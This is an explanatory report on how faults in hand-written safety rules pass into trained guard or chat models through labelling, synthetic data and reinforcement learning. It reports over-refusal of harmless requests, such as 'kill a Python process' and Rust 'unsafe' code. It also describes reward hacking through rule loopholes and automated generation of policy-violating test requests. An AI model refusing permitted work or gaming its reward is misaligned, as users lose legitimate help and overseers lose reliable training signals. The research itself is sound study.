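# Do learned safety policies inherit the blind spots of the hand-written rules that trained them?

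## How written rules become a learned safety policy, and what can go wrong

Developers of AI chat systems have to decide which requests a system should answer, refuse or flag for review. Many begin with hand-written rules, called seed rules in this report. These can be as simple as a list of forbidden words or as detailed as a policy document of many pages. Developers often use them to train a language model, which then makes the decisions on prompts that the rule writers never saw. The trained model's tendency to allow, refuse or flag is its learned safety policy. That model may be the chat system itself or a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts and responses for unsafe content.

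Seed rules contain mistakes. How many they contain is a separate question from what happens to those mistakes after a model learns from the rules.

A very simple rule might flag any prompt containing the word "kill". It would flag "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a program on one's own computer. This is a wrong verdict, meaning that the rule applies but gives the wrong answer. The rule does not apply to "Tell her she won't live to see Friday", a threat that avoids the word, and this is a coverage gap. The rule is also brittle, meaning that its verdict depends on a surface feature and changes when somebody rewords the prompt. It flags a request for ways to kill a neighbour but not the same request with "poison" in place of "kill", so even a correct verdict can be brittle. A blind spot is any kind of case on which the rules systematically give the wrong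 verdict or no verdict.

A gap in the rules does more harm if the developer labels every prompt that matches no rule "harmless", which is the easy thing to do with a keyword filter. The harmful prompts that the rules miss then add a large number of wrong labels to the training data. If the developer instead leaves unmatched prompts out, the training data simply lacks those cases.

Longer rules written in ordinary prose have the same problems. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found contradictions between principles in OpenAI's published specification for its models. They also found places where it gave too little guidance to tell a good response from a mediocre one. When Anthropic introduced a new constitution for its Claude models, it conceded that specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated.

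The Python question comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast ("kill a Python process" against "kill a person"). With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to over-sensitivity to particular words. Llama 2 is an old model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training methods involved, describes developers' control over such behaviour as much improved since. However, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) still uses the Python question to study false refusals in small open models.

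The *XSTest* result does not show that anyone at Meta wrote a keyword rule. A model can pick up the same fault from training examples in which violent words and refusals often appear together. So a model that refuses the Python question has not necessarily inherited the fault from a written rule. To establish inheritance, one has to compare the model with the rule case by case.

### From rules to a trained model

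The teacher is whatever supplies the training signal, and the student is the model that learns from it. Distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's judgments or outputs. The teacher is usually a large neural network and the student a smaller one, but a set of rules can also be the teacher. Fine-tuning further trains a model already trained on a large body of text, using a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well.

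The most direct way to train a classifier on rules is to use them to label a set of prompts, then fine-tune the classifier on the results. Labels produced by a rule or a model without careful human review are called pseudolabels, and training on such cheap, partly wrong labels is called weak supervision. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, whose theory covers models that outperform the rules that trained them, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) stress that the errors in these labels are not random noise. The keyword rule mislabels the Python question every time, whereas a tired human annotator might do so only occasionally. The classifier can correct the error only by learning from similar prompts that the rule labels correctly, such as "How do I stop a Python process?"

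Rules can also guide the writing of training examples. The seed rules are often a constitution, a natural-language list of principles or of permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes requests and answers to fit each entry, and developers then fine-tune a model on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model built this way. Anthropic reports a related practice for Claude, which uses its own constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. With this method, a gap in the list leads to missing examples rather than wrong labels. If no entry covers veiled threats, for example, the generator is not instructed to write any, and the fine-tuned model's behaviour on them depends on how it generalises from the other examples.

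In reinforcement learning, the rules are used to score outputs. The student answers a prompt, and a grader, which is a language model, judges whether the answer satisfies a rule. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) made such judgements directly part of the reward. The student has only the score to learn from, with no model answer to imitate, so training pushes it towards whatever scores well, including answers that meet the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. If a loophole raises the score, the student can therefore learn to use it routinely, even if it would have shown up on only a handful of prompts when the rule was used for labelling.

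### Whether a fault persists, shrinks or spreads

A rule's fault persists when the student makes the same mistake on the same kind of case. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which trains small safety classifiers on a larger one's verdicts, lists as a limitation that the teacher's "blind spots propagate" to every student.

A fault shrinks when the student gets right some of the cases that the rule labelled wrongly, which is called pseudolabel correction, or left unlabelled, which is called coverage expansion. A student can improve on a rule for some kinds of input but not others. When Lang and colleagues trained a classifier of film reviews on a rule that looked for just two words, the student made fewer errors than the rule on negative reviews but did no better on positive ones.

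Spreading is the least intuitive of the three, because the student goes wrong on cases where the teacher was right. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests. They then edited the harm out of the training requests, so that a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet legally. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, which is perhaps unsurprising. But it still refused 71% after a run that mixed in harmless requests with proper answers and gave them four times the weight of the refusals in the training objective. Looser paraphrases, which dropped many of the original details, drew refusals 45% of the time.

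The requests that this model learned to refuse were harmful, but it learned to respond to their innocent wording as well as to the harm itself. Correcting every wrong verdict in the seed rules would not have prevented this.

Whether a student model inherits a fault from its teacher depends partly on the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies a simple class of students, linear models under squared loss, which learn the part of a teacher's error that they can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of the paper's constructions, two groups of teachers have the same average error, but the student's error is twice as large under one group as under the other. No theorem extends this to language models, but if, by analogy, something similar holds for them, a keyword rule is a risky teacher, because "contains the word kill" is about as easy a pattern as a text classifier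 could learn.

### Faults of the rule and faults of whatever applies it

Software can apply a keyword rule by matching text, but a rule such as "refusals should not be judgmental" requires interpretation, and a grader can misapply it even when the rule is sound. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 responses by hand and asked grader models of four sizes to check the same statements about them. Mean accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. Since the statements were the same for every grader, the 50-point difference came from the graders.

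A model that generates training examples may refuse to write the harmful ones, leaving the data without a category that the constitution explicitly lists. Sharma and colleagues added a filtering step to remove such accidental refusals. To someone who examined only the student model, the missing category would look like a gap in the rules.

Flaws in the rules can be separated from mistakes in applying them by keeping the rules fixed and improving the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this on medical and scientific questions, using written scoring criteria instead of safety rules. Measured against the judgments of a panel of three frontier models, a weak grader wrongly gave the model being trained credit about seven times as often as a strong one. But the strong grader could not make up for what the criteria left out.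 Judges who used the criteria preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model, while judges who rated the answers without the criteria preferred the original.

The division is less clear where the wording is vague. Zhang and colleagues gave three frontier models the full OpenAI specification and asked them whether given responses complied. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement among all three had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. That seems due more to the text than to the graders, although a student model trained on one grader's verdicts will learn that grader's reading.

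### Two measures of inheritance

A student that copied the rule's mistakes can have the same overall accuracy as one that swapped them for new ones. To distinguish them, an evaluation can measure how often the student is wrong where the rule was wrong (repeated errors) and how often it is wrong where the rule was right (new errors). Measuring both rates requires a gold set of test cases labelled independently of the rules and the teacher.

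Suppose a rule has error rate *e*, and the policy learned from it has error rate *a* on cases the rule got wrong and *b* on cases the rule got right. The learned policy's total error rate is then *e·a* + (1 − *e*)·*b*. It beats the rule only if the errors it fixes, *e*·(1 − *a*), outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − *e*)·*b*. This is harder when the rule is good, because the rule is then right in nearly all cases, and a small increase in *b* can cancel out a large reduction in *a*.

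Other fields already split errors this way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trains large language models on labels made by smaller ones. It measures how often the student agrees with the teacher separately for cases where the teacher was right and cases where it was wrong, and finds that larger students agree less with the teacher's mistakes. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) compares students with a machine-learned rulebook. On the MIMIC hospital data, a student trained only by fine-tuning corrected the rulebook's error on 6.8% of all test inputs and replaced a correct label with a wrong one on 6.7%, so its accuracy barely differed from the rulebook's even though it changed more than one label in eight. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 8.7% and 4.2%.

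A high rate of repeated errors does not by itself prove inheritance, because any model would miss some hard cases. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the level of agreement with the teacher found in models that received no signal from it. For safety rules, the equivalent control would be a similar model that was never trained on the rules.

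To illustrate the measures, suppose that 200 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. The rule catches 120 of them, misses 80 and falsely flags 30 harmless prompts, which makes 110 errors and 890 correct verdicts. Three hypothetical student models learn from the rule.

| Student | Rule's errors repeated | New errors | Total errors | Wrong where rule was wrong | Wrong where rule was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
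| Copying | 110 | 0 | 110 | 100% | 0% |
| Correcting | 40 | 15 | 55 | 36% | 1.7% |
| Spreading | 80 | 60 | 140 | 73% | 6.7% |

The spreading student repairs 30 of the rule's errors but still ends up worse than the rule, because its 6.7% rate of new errors applies to 890 prompts. The measures also don't separate missed threats from false flags. The correcting student's 40 repeated errors could all be missed threats, or they could be 10 missed threats and all 30 false flags. The difference would matter a good deal to a developer, so both rates are worth computing separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

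If the developer has no gold set and tests each student against the rule's own labels, the copying student, which learned every mistake, scores 100%. The correcting student, which halved the errors, agrees with the rule on 915 prompts, and the spreading student, which increased them by a quarter, agrees on 910. Their scores differ by only half a percentage point.

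## Checking the rules for errors and gaps before training

Two sensible rules can contradict each other when a request triggers both. OpenAI's published specification, the Model Spec, has one rule that a model editing a user's text should change only what the user asked it to change, and another that code meant for use should normally run. Suppose a user pastes in a program with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and reply with only code. Fixing the error breaks the first rule, and leaving it breaks the second. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues found this conflict in the August 2026 version of the document (*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, 2026).

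A developer who notices the conflict before training can settle it by adding one sentence to the rules. Otherwise annotators or graders will settle it case by case, and the student model will learn whatever they decide. The same is true of ambiguous terms, cases that no rule covers, and missing exceptions that make a ban cover harmless requests.

### Stress-testing a specification

Zhang and colleagues searched for faults by generating requests that force a choice between two values, then looking for the ones that models handled differently. They started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had extracted from real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs and split these among three language models, which wrote a request for each. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with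 no caveats. The models also wrote versions in which the user already favoured one of the two values. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs, more than 410,000 requests remained.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used the scale to score every response automatically. They calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of the request's two values and took the larger one as the measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which means that at least two models were three or more points apart. Of 300,000 sufficiently distinct scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

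One test of whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules used responses from five OpenAI models. Three judge models checked the responses against the Model Spec and decided by majority vote. All five responses failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If the rules permit any answer at all, five very different answers should include an acceptable one, so the rules may be at fault when all five fail.

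The association is strong, but a rule writer can use it only to decide where to look. At least one model passed in about nine out of ten of the high-disagreement scenarios, and responses that the judges called ambiguous also counted as failures. Zhang and colleagues give worked examples of tracing five failures to a faulty text, but they don't count how often such failures have that cause.

One of their examples is a contradiction between the principle "assume best intentions" and the safety restrictions. It arises when a request carries some risk, has a plausible research use, and concerns a danger that the specification does not list. Answering such a request conflicts with the safety principles, but refusing it conflicts with assuming best intentions. To illustrate a gap, they use a request from someone in a dangerous situation who wants to build a self-defence tool. All the OpenAI models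 declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every response. A grader working from the same specification would have no reason to score the more helpful refusals higher.

In the stress test, some models also refused harmless requests, which could point to a missing exception in the rules. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is the name of an ordinary feature, while smaller models complied. As with the Python question, the refusal alone isn't enough to tell whether a written rule caused it. Some constitutions try to prevent such refusals by listing permitted content as well as forbidden content.

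### Auditing the text itself

Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree because of their training or ability, even where the rules are clear. If the models all resolve a contradiction the same way, comparing them won't reveal it. Outsiders also don't know which version of the specification OpenAI used for which model.

The method, VeriSpec, therefore examines only the document, not the models' behaviour. It splits the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if some situation meets both conditions and no response can satisfy both requirements, even after considering examples and exceptions elsewhere in the text. The specification already resolves conflicts between rules of different authority by ranking them. Because checking every pair would take more than 80,000 comparisons, VeriSpec sorts related rules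 into 32 groups and has a language model search each group for inconsistencies. For each one, the model must describe a concrete situation, argue that no response would work, and explain why the surrounding text does not resolve the conflict.

The search produced 13 candidate contradictions, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. When the same model searched the same groups without having to give a situation and arguments, it reported 221 candidates, of which three were real. Given the whole document at once, it found no real contradictions. A nearby exception resolves most apparent contradictions.

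Another of the five involves a fictional monologue arguing that slavery should be legal. Under one rule, the model should state clearly that such human rights violations are wrong, and under another, it should help with creative writing without imposing a point of view. In a third, weaker case, one rule allows but does not require polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery. A model that offered no reassurance would satisfy both, so this is arguably not a contradiction by the paper's own definition. Four or five conflicts among 405 rules is few, but it is a minimum because nobody knows how many the search missed. VeriSpec is also designed to find only contradictions, not gaps.

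### Who decides when the rules do not

Giving several models the same definition makes its ambiguous terms easier to find. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue that when models from different vendors read the same short definition and label a conversation differently, the definition is incomplete and each model is relying on its training. At Cisco, they replaced one-paragraph definitions of harm categories with long documents containing decision criteria, boundary rulings and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long.

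When GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether users intended harassment in a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, they disagreed on 22.9 of every 1,000 under the short definition and 0.4 under the long one. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exceptions for cases that had triggered the short definitions, such as fiction with no real target, hostility towards the AI, and security questions with legitimate uses.

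The extra detail helped less when the model was weak. GPT-5.4 Nano still had 5.9 disagreements per 1,000 with Opus, and across all categories 93% of its disagreements were cases that it flagged and Opus did not. It matched harmful keywords and skipped the exclusions that followed them, so a developer who used it as a grader would be training on something close to a keyword rule, even if the document were carefully written. Stronger models may share a misreading, so their agreement does not prove that a definition is good either. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar cycle of rewriting rules until readings converge, along with interpretive instructions modelled on those that American judges use.

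When the rules conflict or don't cover a case, somebody still has to choose a label. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this latitude alignment discretion and tried to measure it. They used two public datasets in which human annotators had chosen the better of two responses, and had GPT-4o judge which response, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Even when the principles agreed, the annotators picked the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14–20% of the time in the second dataset, depending on what they were judging.

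*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes choices of this kind as misreading or ignoring the text. That seems too harsh, since the 21 principles came from a separate project and the annotators were not working from them. GPT-4o's readings also affect the figures. The result does show that a reasonable-looking list of principles can be a poor guide to the labels a model learns from.

A model's earlier training also affects how it ranks principles. Buyl and colleagues worked out how each annotator or model ranked the principles when they conflicted, then counted the pairs that it ordered differently from the human annotators. On Anthropic's dataset, two reward models, which learn to predict human choices and then score outputs during reinforcement learning, differed from the annotators on 14% and 21% of pairs. A Llama 3 model trained with scores from such a reward model differed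 on 71%, compared with 69% before that training, so its original priorities seem to have survived almost intact. However, these are small models, and the researchers asked them to compare responses instead of observing what they wrote.

Two models trained on the same document can behave differently in cases where it doesn't settle what to do. Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 distinct scenarios on which five OpenAI models diverged sharply, although the company publishes a single specification for all of them. When a student model makes a mistake in a case the rules don't cover, the mistake may come from an annotator, a grader or the base model, and correcting the existing rules would not remove it.

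### Deriving cases from a policy

Gaps are harder to find than contradictions. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), which deals with technical standards for communication between devices, explains that a gap is an absence, so no word or malformed sentence marks it. It shows up only when someone constructs a case that the text doesn't settle. There are far too many possible cases to check one by one, so a systematic search needs some way to choose them.

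POLARIS, a system that Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Inverting the Shield*, generates cases from the policy itself. It first splits each clause into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules. A language model then translates each rule into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about all objects of some kind. The firearms rule would become roughly:

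∀x, y: User(x) ∧ Firearm(y) ∧ Distributes(x, y) ⇒ Violation(R)

In words, any user who distributes a firearm breaks rule R. POLARIS next joins the people, objects and actions from all the rules into a graph. It merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user", and a language model adds plausible links, such as one between a chemistry lab and precursor chemicals. A random walk through the graph picks a combination, such as a user who acts as a screenwriter and researches a cyberattack, and a language model turns it into a realistic request. Each request can be traced back to the rule it breaks.

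Lu and colleagues applied this method to 16 policies from nine AI companies and to the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. One run cost $70.52 and produced 28,660 requests, with at least one for every clause. An AI judge rated 92% of the logical translations correct, but only 78% of those for China's rules on synthetic media. Xie and colleagues point out that formal languages tend to flatten the differences between "may", "should" and "must", so any such translation is likely to lose some meaning.

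The requests exposed many failures in small open models. By one judge's count, 13,722 of them succeeded against Mistral 7B, compared with 2,850 from the most productive existing benchmark. Part of that lead may reflect the larger number of requests, since Lu and colleagues matched the number only for a rival automated method. A policy writer can also read the requests before training to see what each clause forbids in practice. But every template ends in a violation, so POLARIS does not search for harmless requests that a clause forbids by mistake. Full clause coverage also means only that each written rule has a test. Harms that no rule covers may go untested, and Lu and colleagues concede "garbage-in, garbage-out".

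### Mapping the cases that a policy covers

A policy map starts from examples of a model's behaviour and works towards the rules. In *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025), each case is a prompt with the model's response, and software plots similar cases close together. The policy writer defines concepts, such as "medical advice", and a language model finds the cases that match. If-then rules refer to these concepts, and one might, for instance, remove endorsements from any response that contains medical advice. A cluster of cases with no rule attached is a possible gap in the rules.

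Twelve safety practitioners at Apple tried the tool on 400 emails and text messages, each paired with a model's summary. The messages came from people who were deliberately writing problem content. When the practitioners first reviewed an existing list of harm categories, four saw no gaps. With the map, all twelve found gaps, and together they wrote 24 new rules. Three of the rules were exceptions for content that the system would ordinarily block, such as non-graphic mentions of death. One participant wanted summaries of threats to go through with a warning, because the person being threatened needs to know.

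The study had no control group, and everyone used the map after working from the list, so extra time may explain part of the improvement. Lam and colleagues also tested the tool's automatic suggestions by hiding eight of the 18 harm categories in a labelled dataset. One run recovered 40% of the hidden categories on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. The tool repeatedly missed adult content and misinformation, possibly because it was instructed to look for harms and these two categories are less overtly harmful than violence.

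### Harms that nobody thought of

All these checks depend on their inputs. VeriSpec and POLARIS start from the written policy. A map shows only the kinds of case in its dataset, so if the dataset contains no veiled threats, the map won't reveal a gap there. The stress test draws on a much wider range of values, but the models that generated its scenarios refused many of the riskier requests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented as a result, so the test has limited coverage in areas where a missing rule could do the most damage.

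Adding more people helps, but it is hard to know when to stop. The twelve Apple practitioners defined 31 concepts for themselves, 28 of them distinct. With so little overlap, a thirteenth practitioner would probably have found something new. Berlin and Swanda report that the necessary exceptions become clear only when a definition is applied to real traffic at scale, and even then cross-model disagreement may miss rare cases. For a new kind of misuse, that traffic may not exist until after the model has been trained and released.

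## Training on labels that rules assign: when the model corrects them and when it copies them

Some faults in the rules survive checking and reach the student model through the labels it trains on. Researchers in weak supervision have studied training on such labels for about a decade, mostly for tasks such as sorting news articles or film reviews. They have found that some students correct many of a rule's mistakes, while others copy all of them.

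The usual procedure, programmatic weak supervision, starts from several small rules called labelling functions, each of which votes for a label or abstains. In *Cheap Learning*, Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024) give the example of sorting news articles by country. An article containing "Canberra" is probably about Australia, and one containing "Boston" is probably about the United States.

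Applying every rule to every input produces a table with one row per input and one column per rule. A label model reduces each row to a single pseudolabel. The simplest label model takes a majority vote among the rules that did not abstain. More elaborate ones estimate each rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, without using any true labels, and weight the votes accordingly. Solmaz, Cirillo and colleagues point out in *Label Augmentation with Reinforced Labeling for Weak Supervision* (2022) that a label model can fail to choose a label when equal numbers of rules vote for different ones, and that it discards inputs on which every rule abstained. The developer trains the student on the remaining inputs and their pseudolabels.

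Three invented safety rules show what can happen to a prompt along the way:

| Prompt | "kill" → harmful | "Python" → harmless | "process" → harmless | Pseudolabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill a Python process? | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| How can I kill my neighbour? | harmful | abstains | abstains | harmful |
| How can I kill a wasps' nest? | harmful | abstains | abstains | harmful (wrong) |
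| Tell her she won't live to see Friday | abstains | abstains | abstains | none, so discarded |

Voting corrects the label on the Python question only because two other rules happen to cover it. No other rule contradicts the wrong label on the wasps' nest, so a more sophisticated label model would not help there. Lang and colleagues note that most methods of combining rules do little better than a majority vote once the student is trained. What the student learns from the remaining wrong labels matters more.

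### Why a rule's errors are not random noise

A rule that labels every article mentioning Boston "United States" will mislabel every article about Boston in Lincolnshire, England, and collecting more articles only adds copies of the error. Occasional random errors are much less harmful because correct labels still outnumber wrong ones in any large group of similar articles. A model trained on enough data can therefore learn the correct label.

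*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, compared the two kinds of error. The researchers represented questions from a science dataset as long lists of numbers taken from inside a language model. The teacher was a simple classifier that used only the first part of each list. The student used the whole list, so it could reproduce anything the teacher did, including its mistakes. A student trained on the teacher's labels was hardly more accurate than the teacher. The researchers then flipped some of the true labels at random until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the teacher's labels. A student trained on this set became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

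Another experiment combined random and systematic errors by adding random flips to a teacher's labels. The student was about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, because it averaged away the random errors but kept the teacher's systematic ones.

Much of the older theory of weak supervision either treated rule errors as noise or ignored how the student learns. Lang and colleagues applied one earlier result to a simple pair of keyword rules. If the rules are wrong on a fraction α of the inputs they label, the result guarantees only that the student is wrong on at most 4α(1 − α) of those inputs, or 36% when α is 10%. It also counts the student as wrong on every input the rules don't label, which is worse than guessing. The result therefore can't explain why students often outperform the rules that trained them.

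### When a student cannot copy a mistake cheaply

Lang and colleagues argue that a student corrects a rule's mistake when fitting that mistake would also make the student wrong on similar cases that the rule labelled correctly. They divide inputs into a covered set S, which receives pseudolabels, and an uncovered set T, which does not, and they treat each true class separately. Among the truly harmless prompts, for example, the rule labels a fraction α of the covered ones wrongly (the bad points) and the rest correctly (the good points).

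Every input also has a neighbourhood of similar inputs, such as its fluent paraphrases. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and its neighbours the same label. The basic version of the theory requires agreement with every neighbour. A more general version allows a small fraction of exceptions, which is more realistic because a determined person can usually find some odd paraphrase that changes a model's label.

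The remaining ingredient, expansion, describes how closely the good points are connected to the bad ones. Take a group U of good points that makes up more than some minimum fraction q of all the good points. Expansion with strength c means that the neighbours of U, written N(U), make up a share of the bad points more than c times as large as U's share of the good points:

P(N(U) | bad) > c · P(U | good)

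If U contains 40% of the good points and c is 0.8, U's neighbours must include more than 32% of the bad points. When c is near 1, the rule's mistakes are mixed in among its correct labels, usually a paraphrase away, and when c is near 0, they are separate from them. The condition only has to hold for groups that some student of the chosen type could label correctly and robustly.

Suppose a student model has learned the correct label for a group of good points, which the rule labels correctly. If the student is robust, it gives their paraphrases the same label. Some of those paraphrases are bad points, which the rule mislabels, so the student labels them correctly where the rule does not. To match the rule's labels on the bad points, the student would have to label paraphrases inconsistently or get the good points wrong too, and training penalises mistakes on the good points.

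The theorem on pseudolabel correction turns this argument into a limit on the student's error. Here *f* is the student, *y* the true label and *ỹ* the rule's label:

err(*f*, *y* | S) ≤ err(*f*, *ỹ* | S) + α(1 − 1.5c) + [2α / (1 − 2α)] · P(*f* not robust | S)

The left side of the inequality is how often the student is wrong on covered inputs of one class, and the first term on the right is how often it disagrees with the rule. With no expansion and a robust student, the inequality reduces to the obvious fact that the student's error is at most its disagreement with the rule plus the rule's own error. Expansion lowers this limit. If the student is robust everywhere, the theorem guarantees that it improves on the rule when the two disagree on fewer than 1.5cα of the inputs, provided that α is below one half and the student fits the rule's labels reasonably well.

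A student that copied the rule perfectly would still be wrong on a fraction α of the inputs. When expansion is strong, so that the rule's mistakes lie among its correct labels, a student can copy the rule perfectly only if it is brittle, meaning that it is not robust on many of the inputs.

The theorem on coverage expansion deals with inputs that no rule labelled:

err(*f*, *y* | T) ≤ max(q, [err(*f*, *ỹ* | S) − cα] / [c(1 − 2α)]) + [1 + α / (1 − 2α)] · P(*f* not robust | T)

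This time the uncovered inputs must have neighbours among both the good and the bad covered points. If a robust student is wrong about a group of uncovered inputs, it is also wrong about their neighbours among the good points, and so disagrees with the rule there. Widespread errors on the uncovered inputs would therefore show up as extra disagreement with the rule on the covered ones. In the ideal case, where c is 1 and the student disagrees with the rule only where the rule is wrong, the large fraction in the formula is zero.

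### A rule with two words

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using the two-word rule mentioned earlier. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. It covers 6% of the reviews, about 1,500 of the 25,000 training reviews.

The main student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers trained it five times on different samples of the covered reviews and decided when to stop training without using true labels. They compared it with a bag-of-words student, which receives only the count of each word in a review.

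| Reviews | Rule's error | SentenceBERT student (worst of five runs) | Bag-of-words student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Covered, positive | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| Uncovered, negative | no label | 16% | 0% |
| Uncovered, positive | no label | 29% | 100% |

The bag-of-words student learned nothing useful beyond the two words. It repeated all the rule's mistakes and classified every review the rule didn't cover as negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. The SentenceBERT student averaged 81.8%. When trained on true labels instead, the two students reached 84.9% and 89.4%, so the bag-of-words student was able to learn the task, but an easier pattern fitted the rule's labels exactly.

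Solmaz and colleagues saw a similar failure when they used five rules to train a student model, based on word counts, to detect spam comments on YouTube. The student caught 2% of the spam. When they extended each rule's votes to similar comments before training, the student caught 47%, and 98% of the comments it flagged were spam.

The SentenceBERT student did better on one class than the other. To test whether the theory could explain the difference, Lang and colleagues estimated expansion by generating paraphrases. In one example, the rule gives a positive label to a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden". One language model paraphrased the review without either keyword, and GPT-4 then rewrote the paraphrase with "horrible", producing a near neighbour that the rule labels correctly.

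The estimated expansion was 0.848 for negative reviews and 0.497 for positive ones. On covered positive reviews, the student disagreed with the rule 29% of the time, so the theorem limits its error to

0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 1.5 × 0.497) ≈ 0.37

That is above the rule's error of 0.33, so the theorem does not predict any correction, and there was none in the worst run. For negative reviews, where the disagreement was 12%, the same calculation gives about 0.09, which is below the rule's error of 0.11. A tighter version of the theorem gives 0.05. On reviews the rule did not cover, the limits were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones, and the observed errors were 16% and 29%.

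The agreement between theory and experiment is encouraging, but it rests on one dataset and one rule. The calculations leave out the term for inputs on which the student is not robust, so they are indications rather than guarantees. The researchers estimated expansion with a heuristic search. To check that paraphrasing had not changed a review's meaning, they used a classifier trained on true labels, so a developer who has only the rules couldn't run the same check.

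The table also makes the result for positive reviews look worse than it was. Averaged over the five runs, the student's error was about 31%, slightly better than the rule's 33%, although the runs varied too much for the difference to mean much. With two classes, the student's error and its disagreement with the rule together determine how many of the rule's mistakes it repeated. On positive reviews, it repeated roughly 60% of them and added new errors on about 23% of the reviews that the rule had labelled correctly. On negative reviews, the figures were about 14% and 3%. These are rough estimates, because the published worst-case figures may come from different runs. They suggest that on positive reviews the student did not simply copy the rule, but fixed many of its errors and introduced about as many new ones.

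### Stronger students and easier mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* looked for the same effects in much larger models. The teachers were small language models instead of written rules, which makes their mistakes less simple than a keyword filter's. The students came from the GPT-4 family. For each task, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on true labels a student could close using only the teacher's labels:

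gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher)

On 22 language classification tasks, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. They usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, which is probably the closest of these tasks to applying a safety policy.

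Students also picked up their teachers' errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but the researchers needed true labels to find that peak. When they used the teacher's labels to decide when to stop, the students recovered 10 points less of the gap than they had at the peak.

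Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake while holding the error rate fixed. They flipped some of the true labels, choosing the longest inputs in one version, the shortest in another and random inputs in a third. Students learned the errors on the longest inputs much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With random flips, accuracy often improved throughout training. Input length is a surface feature much like a keyword, so this experiment resembles training on a hand-written rule more closely than the main experiment does.

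In the most extreme version, the researchers added a sentence to every input that stated the teacher's verdict and asked for the student's opinion. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's, raised recovery to nearly 80% on the original tasks but only to 4.6% in this version.

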